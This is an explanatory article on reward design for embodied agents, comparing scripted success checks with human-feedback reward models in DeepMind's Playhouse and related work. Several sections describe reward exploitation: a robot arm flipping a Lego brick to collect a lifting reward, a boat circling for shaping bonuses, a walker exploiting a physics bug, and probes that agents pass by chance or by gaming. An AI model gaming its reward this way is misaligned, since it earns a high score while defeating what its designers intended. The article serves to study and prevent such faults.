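# Human feedback and scripted rewards as training signals for embodied agents

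## Instructions, rewards and the two places a reward can come from

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a simulated or robotic body in a three-dimensional world. People direct such agents in ordinary language, for example by asking one to find a book or count the chairs. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, gives the example of asking an agent "to set a cup down near you". One way to train an agent to carry out such requests is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries different behaviours and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. The reward therefore has to be high when the agent has done what the speaker wanted and low when it has not.

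That number is hard to define even for the cup. The speaker can phrase the request in dozens of ways, and the agent can comply in many ways, such as by leaving the cup on the floor or on a table at the speaker's elbow, to the left or to the right. Some details, like the cup's colour, should make no difference. "Near" also has no fixed size, since an arm's length is near for a cup but dangerously close for a moving car. A smaller distance isn't always better, either. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of a request to put a ball close to a box, where putting the ball inside the box gets it as close as possible but is probably not what the speaker wants.

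The reward can come from a script or from human feedback. For a scripted reward, a programmer writes code that checks the state of the world and returns a score. For a human-feedback reward, people judge the agent's behaviour, and engineers fit a neural network, called a reward model, to those judgements. The reward model's output is the reward.

### How a reward changes behaviour

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and any text someone has sent it, and picks an action. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. In practice, it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, such as five minutes in a simulated house. The reward $r_t$ is the score at step $t$, and it may well be zero at most steps.

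Since an early action can matter for a much later reward, training looks at the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so training slightly favours the faster route. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, the agent's horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 25 steps for the $\gamma = 0.96$ that DeepMind's team used in 2022.

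The simplest training procedure is the policy gradient. The current policy runs for an episode $\tau$, and the computer records every state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ and adds up the rewards into a return $R(\tau)$. It then changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by a small step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest, $R(\tau)$ sets how far to move in that direction, and $\alpha$ keeps the step small. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course* summarizes the update as raising the probabilities of the episode's actions when the return is high and lowering them when it is low. Strictly, a low but positive return still raises them, only less. Practical systems usually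 subtract an estimate of the expected return, so that an episode with a lower return than expected does lower them. Then the new policy runs, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose an agent that hears the cup request picks up the cup in three attempts out of ten and a book in the other seven. Only the cup attempts can end in a reward. After an update, the policy reaches for the cup a little more often, so more attempts in the next batch earn a reward and further updates reinforce the behaviour. The update rule moves the policy towards whatever raises the return, without reference to what the speaker meant, so the source of the reward matters a great deal.

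### Why training starts from imitation

A network with random parameters produces random movement, which almost never carries the right cup to the right place. Murphy calls the general problem sparse reward. The score is zero for nearly all states and actions, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of an agent that succeeds with probability one in a thousand. A human judge would have to watch about 1,000 trials before seeing one success.

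The same paper makes the point in terms of information. The entropy of the verdicts, a measure of how unpredictable they are, limits how much information the agent can get from them about its behaviour. The limit is about 0.011 bits per verdict at a success rate of one in a thousand, and about 0.88 bits, nearly eighty times as much, at a success rate of 70%.

So designers usually begin with behavioural cloning (BC), which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. People perform tasks while a computer logs what they saw and did. The network then learns to predict, at each moment of the recording, the action the person took next, by minimising

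$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}),$$

where $o_{\le t}$ stands for everything the person had observed up to that moment. The loss falls as the network gives higher probability to the human's choices. Cloning needs no reward, and the agent does not have to act while it learns. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), DeepMind's team used it, together with an auxiliary task of matching images to text, to build an agent that succeeded in over 70% of live interactions with people. That is about where verdicts become informative.

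Cloning alone has two weaknesses. First, it gives every moment of a recording equal weight, although idling made up 69% of the team's recordings on average. As *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) points out, the loss gives doing nothing the same weight as a grasp that may happen only once and decide the whole task. Second, the agent drifts. A small mistake puts it in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the episode's length. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems, because the agent practises in the situations its own actions lead to and the return depends on the moments that matter.

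The case for starting with behavioural cloning applies to both scripted and human rewards. If an agent moves aimlessly, a script that checks for a cup beside the speaker will return zero, as a human judge would, but each human judgment also takes up somebody's time.

### The same request under each reward

For a scripted version of the cup request, a programmer has to turn "near" into a number. The 2020 study contains a close relative, one of its probe tasks, which pair a templated instruction with a scripted check of success. The template reads "Put an X near a Y". Before the episode starts, the code makes sure that no object of type X already lies within one metre of an object of type Y. If at any later time step one does, the episode ends with a score of one, and after two minutes without success it ends with zero. For the cup, the equivalent test would compare two sets of coordinates:

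$$r = 1 \text{ if } \lVert p_{\text{cup}} - p_{\text{speaker}} \rVert < 1 \text{ metre, otherwise } 0.$$

A scripted reward is fast, cheap and perfectly consistent, but it replaces the speaker's idea of "near" with the programmer's. When the team had people play the positioning task without telling them whether they had succeeded, the script passed only 65% of their attempts. Some of the failures may have been plain errors, but it seems unlikely that adults would fail a third of the time at putting a toy next to a bed. The team thought that players' intuitions about when a task was done did not always match the programmed definition.

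A human-feedback reward uses people's judgements instead of a fixed one-metre threshold. People watch recordings of agents attempting many kinds of requests and mark where things went well or badly. For the cup, they would probably give good marks when the agent picks it up and when it sets it down within reach, and a bad mark to an agent that fetched a book. A network learns to predict these marks from the images and dialogue, then scores new attempts that no person has watched. The reward therefore depends on what the raters mean by "near", but also on their mistakes and on what the network fails to learn.

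### The Playhouse

DeepMind compared the two signals in the Playhouse, a simulated house that its team built with the Unity game engine. Each episode takes place in a new arrangement of adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, with furniture, toys and household objects in random positions. People and agents communicate by typed text and control avatars, virtual robots that can walk, look around, and grasp, turn, push and pull things. The 2021 agent saw the house through an image of 96 by 72 pixels.

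Each interaction has a setter, who gives instructions or asks questions, and a solver, who carries them out or answers. To collect data for cloning, the team paired people with each other and recorded almost three years of play, which contained 778,808 different setter instructions. Later, a person played the setter and an agent played the solver.

Setters worked in two modes. In the free-form mode they chose any instruction or question they liked. In the prompted mode they improvised on a general cue. Given "Ask the other player to bring you something", for example, a setter might ask, "Hand me the red object from the shelf." A cue could also include a modifier, such as an instruction to use proximity words like "near", "far" or "next to". The 2021 paper argues for combining the two modes on the grounds that entirely free play may settle into a few favourite games and take simple skills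 for granted, while fully templated play would require researchers to foresee every kind of request worth learning. Free-form setters did produce requests that nobody would have put in a template, such as telling the solver to knock a tennis ball off a stool "so that it rolls near the clock, or somewhere near it".

The team did not try to write a distance check for each of several hundred thousand such sentences. It judged programmed rewards infeasible for the Playhouse as a whole, because the range of interactions was too large to predict and success was often a matter of opinion. It could script rewards only for a handful of templated tasks.

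### Judge, practice instructions and prior knowledge

Two agents trained on different rewards usually differ in other ways, so an effect credited to the reward may have another cause. Any comparison should separate the effects of who or what judges success, which instructions the agent practises on, and what it had learned before reinforcement learning began.

A team can train an agent on scripted rewards and have people rate it afterwards, or train it on human feedback and test it with a script, and the choice changes the result. In one recording from 2020, a setter looking at a red toy aeroplane asked for "the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table, found a blue keyboard beside it and lifted that. The team counted this as a success because the words fitted the keyboard as well as the aeroplane. A script that expected the aeroplane would have scored it zero. Human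 evaluation also has faults. When people rated recorded attempts for *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, they reached close to 90% balanced accuracy against reference episodes, so some of their verdicts were wrong. In live sessions, setters also tended to give somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which inflates those agents' scores.

In the Playhouse comparison, the most likely confound is that the two agents practised on different instructions. The agent with the human-feedback reward practised mainly by setter replay, in which the simulator rebuilt the house from a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's part step by step while the agent acted freely. It therefore practised on sentences that people had really typed, but it got little practice at conversation because the recorded setter could not answer a question or react to a mistake. The agent with the scripted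 reward practised on six templated tasks: going to an object, lifting one, positioning one beside another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something was in the room. "Put X next to Y" is very different from a request that one setter typed, "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object". If the scripted agent then struggles with real people, the cause may be the script's definition of success or the narrow range of practice sentences, and the comparison alone cannot show which. Training an agent on the six templates with a human-feedback reward would help to separate the two. Nobody has scripts for rewarding free-form requests, so the narrow practice is partly a consequence of using a scripted reward.

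The two agents were more evenly matched in prior knowledge. The 2022 paper labels both "BC+RL", meaning that each combined behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning. Prior knowledge can vary enormously between projects, and a reward that works well from one starting point may be useless from another. The team saw this on a small scale in 2020, with the task of putting a named object on a bed. The reward came from a network that learned to tell human recordings from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that learned from this reward without cloning never improved on its random starting point. With cloning added, the same approach gave the best results of any method the team tried on the task.

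## How a scripted reward is written and how agents exploit it

A programmer who scripts a reward must decide in advance what instruction the agent will get, which facts about the world count as success, and when the code gives the reward. The Playhouse probe tasks are small enough to show each decision. DeepMind's team first wrote them to test agents, and trained agents on them only in its 2022 comparison.

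### From an instruction to a test

To script a reward for the instruction "Put X next to Y", the programmer first lists the words that can fill the template. X has to be something the agent can carry, such as a ball or a teddy bear, while Y can also be a bed or a table. The programmer then chooses the state variables, which are the quantities in the simulator's memory that the code will read. For this instruction, the type and position of each object are enough. The code tests whether the two objects are within a threshold distance of each other. Finally, the programmer decides whether to give the reward the first time the test passes, every time it passes, or only at the end of the episode.

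The positioning task in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* pays at the first moment and stops. If distances run between the centres of objects, which is a simplifying assumption, the code comes to this:

Before each episode, the script picks a movable object type X and another type Y. It redraws the room if any X is within 1.0 m of any Y. It then waits up to 10 seconds before showing the instruction "Put an X next to a Y".

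at every time step:
    for every object x of type X and every object y of type Y:
        if distance(centre of x, centre of y) < 1.0 m:
            pay 1 and end the episode
    if 2 minutes have passed:
        pay 0 and end the episode
```

Without the check on the starting room, an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing where a ball already lay beside a bed.

Suppose X is a ball and Y is a bed 2.4 metres long and 1.4 metres wide, centred at (3.0, 2.0) on the floor plan. All coordinates here are invented.

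| What the agent does | Ball's centre | Distance to bed's centre | Script pays | A person would probably call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the ball down against the long side of the bed | (3.0, 2.8) | 0.8 m | 1 | Success |
| Carries the ball past the bed on the way to another room | (3.0, 2.9) | 0.9 m | 1 | Failure |
| Sets the ball down against the foot of the bed | (1.7, 2.0) | 1.3 m | 0 | Success |

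Carrying the ball past the bed is a false positive, because the code checks only one time step and not whether the agent has let go. The ball at the foot of the bed is a false negative, because half the bed's length already exceeds the threshold. A programmer could fix both by measuring from the nearest edge of the bed and requiring the ball to lie still, out of the agent's grip, for a second. But a ball in the middle of the mattress would then be at distance zero, and it's debatable whether that counts as "next to" the bed.

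The 2020 results give some idea of how often an agent can pass by luck. An agent trained by behavioural cloning without seeing the text of the instructions passed 19% of the trials that asked it to go somewhere and 12% of the positioning trials. An otherwise similar agent that could read the instructions passed 14% of the positioning trials, so most of its positioning score may have been chance.

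### The six probe tasks

The other probe tasks follow the same pattern, with a different test for each template. The last column gives the share of trials that human players passed without feedback.

| Task | Template | What the code accepts | Time limit | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go near the X | Agent within 1 m of the target | 30 s | 84% |
| Lift | Lift an X | An X raised higher than 1 m, with no other object picked up first | 2 min | 93% |
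| Position | Put an X near a Y | Any X within 1 m of any Y | 2 min | 65% |
| Colour | What colour is the X? | A reply on the list of allowed colours | 2 min | 73% |
| Count | How many X are there in the room? | The right number, from zero to five | 2 min | 85% |
| Exist | Is there an X in the room? | The right yes or no | 2 min | 80% |

Adults are unlikely to have misjudged the colour of more than a quarter of the objects, so vocabulary is a more plausible cause. In a separate automatic check of setters' language, the team attributed people's imperfect score to colour words missing from the check's dictionary. Timing may also matter, because the colour task ends as soon as the player types anything, and a reply such as "let me look" would score zero.

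The counting task has a different weakness. Zero, one and two are the most common correct answers, so a player can do fairly well by guessing. An agent with no vision got 28% of the counting questions right, the same as the team's best overall agent, so that score is no evidence that the best agent could count. The team warned that scores on this task mean little without such a comparison. For the yes-or-no task, the team made the two answers about equally common, which removes the benefit of always giving the same one.

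*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* uses lifting, seemingly the easiest test to write, to show why scripted rewards needed constant refinement. The programmer has to specify how high the object must go, whether that height depends on the object, and where to measure it from. If the threshold is one metre and a toy is already higher than that on a shelf, a test of absolute height would pass as soon as the agent grasped the toy. A test of the change in height would require the agent to raise it another metre, which few people would expect from the word "lift".

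Open questions, such as the team's example "what are you looking at right now", are even harder to score. The colour task works because a short list covers most correct replies, but an agent facing a bed could truthfully answer "a bed", "the blue thing by the window" or "the place where you told me to put the ball". A programmer would have to write code that decides whether any English description fits the agent's current view.

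Effort spent on a probe may also be wasted, because the team could not tell in advance which probes would agree with human ratings. Once agents became fairly competent, overall probe scores agreed poorly with those ratings. Even a probe that does agree can be gamed. The team pointed out that someone could hand-build an agent that excels at one motor task but cannot speak.

### Detecting success from the screen

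All six tests get the locations of things from the simulator. Commercial video games generally don't provide this information. For these games, *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's project to build an agent that follows instructions in many 3D games, used detectors based on what a player sees and does. Some use optical character recognition, which converts images of text into text, to read the pop-ups and menus that games use to announce events. Others check the colours of pixels or the agent's keyboard and mouse actions.

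During reinforcement learning, each SIMA 2 task consists of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checks for success. The team asked people to explore from random game states and suggest things to do there. It also ran the checking functions over recordings of human play to find moments when someone completed a goal, then paired each moment with a nearby earlier state. Finally, it dropped tasks that a person could not finish within the time limit.

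Text on a screen is a less reliable sign of success than an object's position. Suppose the instruction is "Craft a stone axe" and the detector looks for the words "stone axe". The words might appear either when the player makes the axe or when the player scrolls past it in a menu. A detector that fires the first time the words appear would count either as success.

The team later tightened its evaluation suite in two ways that address this kind of problem. Where it made sense, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, which favours an agent that stops once the task is done. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after completion. An agent that stays still is easier to direct because the user can give the next instruction from a predictable state. The earlier SIMA 1 agent scored lower on the new suite than on the original one. Removing accidental successes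 may explain some of the drop, but the team also added many sequences in which the agent must complete every step, so it is unclear how much.

These two rules belong to the evaluation suite. For the training reward, the team reports only that some tasks had additional shaped rewards to make the agent better at following instructions and easier to control.

Stricter rules can also reject good behaviour. A player who crafts the axe and immediately turns to show it to someone could break the limit on further actions. Time limits have the same effect, and some of SIMA 2's were as short as three seconds. Experienced human players often ran out of time, partly because of network delays and because they weren't paying attention at the start, so the team reported human scores both with and without the limit. For tasks that no detector could handle, the team asked five people to rate each video.

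### Sparse and shaped rewards

A sparse reward is given only for success, so it specifies the goal but not how to reach it. Shaping adds smaller rewards for progress, so an agent that has never succeeded still has something to learn from.

The difference can decide whether an agent learns at all, as Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, showed with a simulated robot arm. The arm had 7.5 seconds, or 150 time steps, to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The team compared four rewards, training ten agents on each:

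- A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and nothing else produced no progress on the full task.
- An extra 0.25 for holding the brick led agents to grasp it, but slowly.
- A further 0.125 for reaching the brick made them grasp it much sooner, but they still did not learn to stack.
- Adding terms that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick, and as the held brick approached the second, finally produced agents that completed the task.

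Besides shaping, starting some episodes partway through the task can help an agent learn from a sparse reward. The same team started these episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack. The plain reward of 1 for stacked bricks was then enough. Every agent learned the full task within a million time steps, compared with up to ten million for agents that used shaping and always started at the beginning of the task. The drawback is that this method needs a person or controller that can already do the task.

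*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a pretrained vision and language model further trained to output robot actions. The researchers deliberately weakened the shaping in a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, for example by rewarding only the pickup of an object. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm averaged 34% success within the allotted number of steps. The average rose to 78% when the VLA model occasionally suggested a direction of movement early in training, even though that model succeeded only about 40% of the time on its own. The weak rewards mostly kept the agents from learning, and there was no sign that the agents had found a loophole.

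### The flipped brick

Shaping also gives an agent more things to exploit. Popov and colleagues found three unexpected behaviours while designing their rewards. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping taught the arm to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, the arm held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. An agent that has rarely or never completed a stack has good evidence that it will lose the grasping reward, but almost no evidence of the stacking reward that follows.

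The third case became a standard example of reward exploitation, meaning behaviour that scores highly on the reward without doing what its designers wanted. The arm received the grasping reward when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, but the code measured this height from the wrong point on the brick. By turning the brick over, the arm could raise that point above the threshold and collect the reward without grasping the brick, which still lay on the table. The team's description of the reward said that reaching this height was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick", which is true if the code measures the right part of the brick.

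Retellings often get the reward rule slightly wrong. DeepMind (2020) wrote in *Specification gaming* that the agent was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that lifting it higher earned more. Krakovna corrected this in a comment on the post, saying that the agent got a fixed reward once the bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up. This explains why the agent did not go on to place the upturned brick on top of the other one, which would have been much harder and earned the same shaping reward.

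The post suggests a fuller test that also requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. A designer can easily leave out one such condition and may not notice while the agent is weak. A better learning algorithm is more likely to find the loophole, so improvements in training can expose faults in a reward that used to work. The fault may also lie outside the reward. In another case from the post, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a bug in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

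### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Better reward design can prevent some exploitation of shaping. The 2020 post describes an agent that steered a boat in the game *Coast Runners*, where the aim was to finish a race quickly. The agent also earned a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under this combined reward was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

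Suppose the cup from the previous section is 3 metres from the speaker, the agent can move it 1 metre per step, and delivering it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A programmer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the cup closer, with no penalty for moving it away again. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the speaker yields a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 3.52$, where the last term is the delivery reward. Moving the cup back and forth forever yields $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots \approx 5.26$, so the agent does better by never delivering it.

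Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state, and pays the following bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding this bonus to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof idea is that the bonuses cancel when the agent adds them up over time:

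$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is bounded, the total shaping bonus depends only on the starting state. Every policy that starts there receives the same total bonus, so the policy with the highest return before shaping still has the highest return afterwards.

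For the cup, a natural potential is the negative of the distance to the speaker. Delivering the cup directly now earns a total bonus of 3 plus the discounted delivery reward of 0.81, while moving it back and forth forever earns only the bonus of 3. The difference is 0.81, the same as it would be without shaping.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a loop can earn a bonus, although people sometimes summarise the result as saying it earns none. In the example, moving the cup from 3 metres to 2 earns 1.2 and moving it back loses 0.7, for a total of 0.57 after discounting. Leaving the cup at 3 metres for two steps also earns 0.57, so the agent gains no more by looping than by waiting.

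Episodes that end need an extra condition, usually that the potential is zero in every final state. Otherwise, if time can run out with the cup at different distances, the last term of the sum doesn't vanish, and it varies with what the agent did.

The theorem also has a converse. *Robusta* (2021) restates it as follows: for any bonus not of this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would need to know more about the task to be sure. Later attempts to widen the class of safe bonuses have had problems. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that researchers proposed a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, but that others showed in 2022 that the conversion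 could change the optimal policy. The 2022 group suggested shrinking the shaping reward to zero during training.

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's optimal policies, even if they exploit a flaw in it. If the underlying test accepts a ball that the agent merely carries past the bed, the agent will still be rewarded for doing so after shaping. The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, and an agent with limited training may learn a worse one.

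### How experts tune rewards

In practice, designers mostly adjust their rewards until the agent behaves acceptably. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked teams that had published driving papers how they arrived at their rewards, and all eight that answered described some form of trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed did the same, and then tested the effects of trial and error in an experiment.

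In one study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to train an agent in a tiny grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The aim is to keep the agent fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry expresses the aim exactly, and every algorithm the participants could choose was able to learn from it.

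Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% of them submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed to do the task properly in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

One participant's reward gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The optimal policy for this reward was to drink forever, even though the ranking of situations looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can collect 0.3 repeatedly. If it sets off for food nine steps away, it has only a 39% chance of arriving without becoming thirsty, and it receives −1 for each step it spends hungry and thirsty.

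The researchers traced most such errors to this way of thinking. In spoken comments, 83% of participants rated how good each situation was, but only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards over time. This matters because an agent may collect more total reward by prolonging a moderately good situation than by working toward an excellent one.

Trial and error caused a second problem, which the study calls overfitting, where a reward can suit one learning algorithm but fail with another. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms. The researchers also tested 5,196 reward functions and found that their ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to their ranking with 0.8. A scripted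 reward that produces a good agent may therefore owe some of its success to the particular settings its designer tuned it for.

The study used only one simple grid world, and participants had an hour, which is less time than a real project would allow. However, they knew exactly what counted as success, which the designer of "Put X next to Y" does not, and they still went wrong when turning that clear goal into four numbers.

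### Inspecting and repairing a script

The argument for scripted rewards is that their faults are easy to find and fix. DeepMind's team typically ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes per probe task, which would be a lot of video for people to watch. Because the code applies the same rule every time, a change in score comes from the agent or the sampled rooms, not from rater fatigue. A programmer can also read the reward code. In the Lego case, the fault was a single misplaced reference point, which the designer could move before training again. Agents can exploit reward models too, but a reward model has no comparable line of code to correct.

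This advantage depends on designers letting others inspect the reward. Of the ten driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. The researchers conducting the review had to get the details of the other nine from their authors.

Someone also has to notice that the reward needs repair. An upside-down brick is obvious on video, but a table of scores does not distinguish a ball carried past a bed from one placed beside it. One way to look for such mismatches is to ask a person which behaviours they prefer and compare the answers with the preferences the reward implies. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of this agreement, with the caveat that it can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences differ from their real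 ones. Checking a script this way reintroduces the human judgement and error that the script was meant to avoid.

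## How people's judgements become a reward

DeepMind's team built its human-feedback reward from marks that people placed on recordings of play. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method, from the raters' clicks to the agent's policy updates.

### Marking moments

The raters watched recordings of people giving instructions to the cloned agent, and recordings of pairs of people playing together, which gave the team long stretches of good behaviour. In other recordings, a second person, the co-pilot, followed the agent's camera view, took over the avatar when the agent failed, finished the task and handed control back. These recordings show a mistake and its correction in the same house, with the same request.

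Raters watched the video from the solver's viewpoint, with the dialogue alongside, and moved the mouse left or right to scan through it. They clicked to mark a particular moment as positive or negative. They were told to mark a moment as positive when the solver completed an instruction or did something that "brings them closer to completing the instruction", and as negative when the solver made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant.

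The team's example was a request to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing it on the shelf all deserve positive marks. Picking up something else deserves a negative mark, and so does knocking over other objects, although the request doesn't mention them. A programmer scripting the reward would have to think of that side effect and write a separate test for it.

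Raters also marked each thing the solver said. If the setter asks for a ball in a box and the solver asks which of two balls is meant, raters mark the question positively because it is relevant. In the scripted colour task, any such question would have counted as a wrong answer.

The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 14 per episode. The episodes add up to almost three and a half years of video. People playing together got through about four instructions per episode, which works out to three or four marks per instruction, where a sparse scripted reward would give a single score. On average, only 1.2 people rated each episode, so most marks could not be checked against another person's.

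The marks are still rare compared with the agent's time steps. The agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, whose design the team reused, receives 3.75 observations per second, or 1,125 in five minutes. Only about one step in 80 has a mark, but the reward model has to output a number for every step.

### Why raters did not compare two recordings

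The best-known way to learn a reward from people was to show them two pieces of behaviour and ask which was better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with clips one to two seconds long from simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical choice. A network $\hat r$ assigned a reward to every step, and the difference between the clips' total rewards determined how likely the model thought a person was to prefer the first:

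$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, introduced in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same idea. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Comparing two clips is easy when both show the same simulated robot trying to run. In the Playhouse, two episodes have different houses, conversations and requests, so it is hard to say whether an agent that fetched the wrong duck did better than one that miscounted some bananas. Shorter clips would not obviously help, because two seconds of walking down a corridor may be progress or aimless wandering, depending on what the setter asked for earlier.

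The team considered having people attempt the same interaction twice from an identical start. With a real robot, someone would have to put every object back in its place between attempts. Even in a simulator, two long conversations soon diverge too much to compare.

It therefore compared two moments of the same episode, which share a house, a conversation and usually a request. Earlier robotics work had found another reason to compare moments within an episode. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), annotators sketched a curve of how well a robot was doing throughout a video. They largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better but often used different scales, so the researchers trained their reward model to rank moments within each episode. The Playhouse raters gave only a plus or a minus, so they did not have to choose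 a scale.

More recent evidence also favours comparing moments within an episode. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drops a cup while moving it to a shelf. Nobody can say exactly what percentage of the task remains, but the robot is clearly further from finishing than it was just before the drop. On four simulated tasks, the team started with a reward model trained on elapsed time in successful episodes. Adding comparisons between moments of one episode produced better policies than adding comparisons between whole episodes.

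### The inter-temporal Bradley-Terry loss

DeepMind's team called its reward model the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model, because it compares moments in time. The network reads everything the solver has seen and heard up to time $t$ and outputs one number, the utility $U_t$. During training, the algorithm takes two moments of an episode, $t_1$ and a later $t_2$, and looks at the marks between them. Writing $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the two utilities, the loss is

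$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(u_2 - u_1) & \text{if there are only positive marks between them} \\ -\ln \sigma(u_1 - u_2) & \text{if there are only negative marks} \\ C\,(u_2 - u_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks} \end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in utility into a probability, and the constant $C$ sets the weight of unmarked intervals. If the interval contains marks of both signs, the algorithm skips the pair.

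Suppose the utility is 0.2 before the solver picks up the duck and 1.4 afterwards, with a positive mark in between. The model gives a probability of $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$ that the rater prefers the later moment, so the loss is $-\ln 0.77 \approx 0.26$, and training will widen the gap a little. With a negative mark, the loss would be about 1.46, and training would push the later utility down much harder. With no mark, the loss would be $1.44\,C$, and training would pull the two utilities together. Without this third term, the utility could drift up and down for minutes while nothing happened, and the agent would collect rewards for the drift.

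The version above comes from the pseudocode in the paper's appendix and is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with one added term. The formula in the main text reverses the two utilities, has no minus sign and omits the term for unmarked intervals. Minimising it as printed would still raise the later utility after a positive mark, but the loss could fall without limit as the gap between the utilities widened.

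This example shows what the model learns from the marks and what it has to infer. The solver starts at moment A, has picked up the duck by B, still holds it at C, and has dropped it in the corridor by D. The rater marks the pick-up positive and the drop negative.

| Pair of moments | Marks in between | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, A and C | Positive | Raises the later utility relative to the earlier one |
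| B and C | None | Pulls the utilities together |
| B and D, C and D | Negative | Lowers the later utility relative to the earlier one |
| A and D | Both | None |

The marks in this episode give the signs of the rise and the fall but not their sizes, so the network can't learn from this episode whether a duck in the corridor is better or worse than a duck in its original place. How it ranks the two depends on how large it makes each change.

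The amount by which utility changes at an event mostly reflects how consistently people mark that kind of event. If nine out of ten marks on similar events are positive, the loss is lowest when utility rises by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, since $\sigma(2.2) \approx 0.9$. A trivial event that everybody approves of can therefore earn more reward than an important one that raters disagree about. The team acknowledged that its method treats every mark as equally important.

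The published IBT algorithm also counts mistaken clicks in full, although the large number of marks should average out many random errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random, to limit how much a few mistakes could distort the scores.

### Training the reward model

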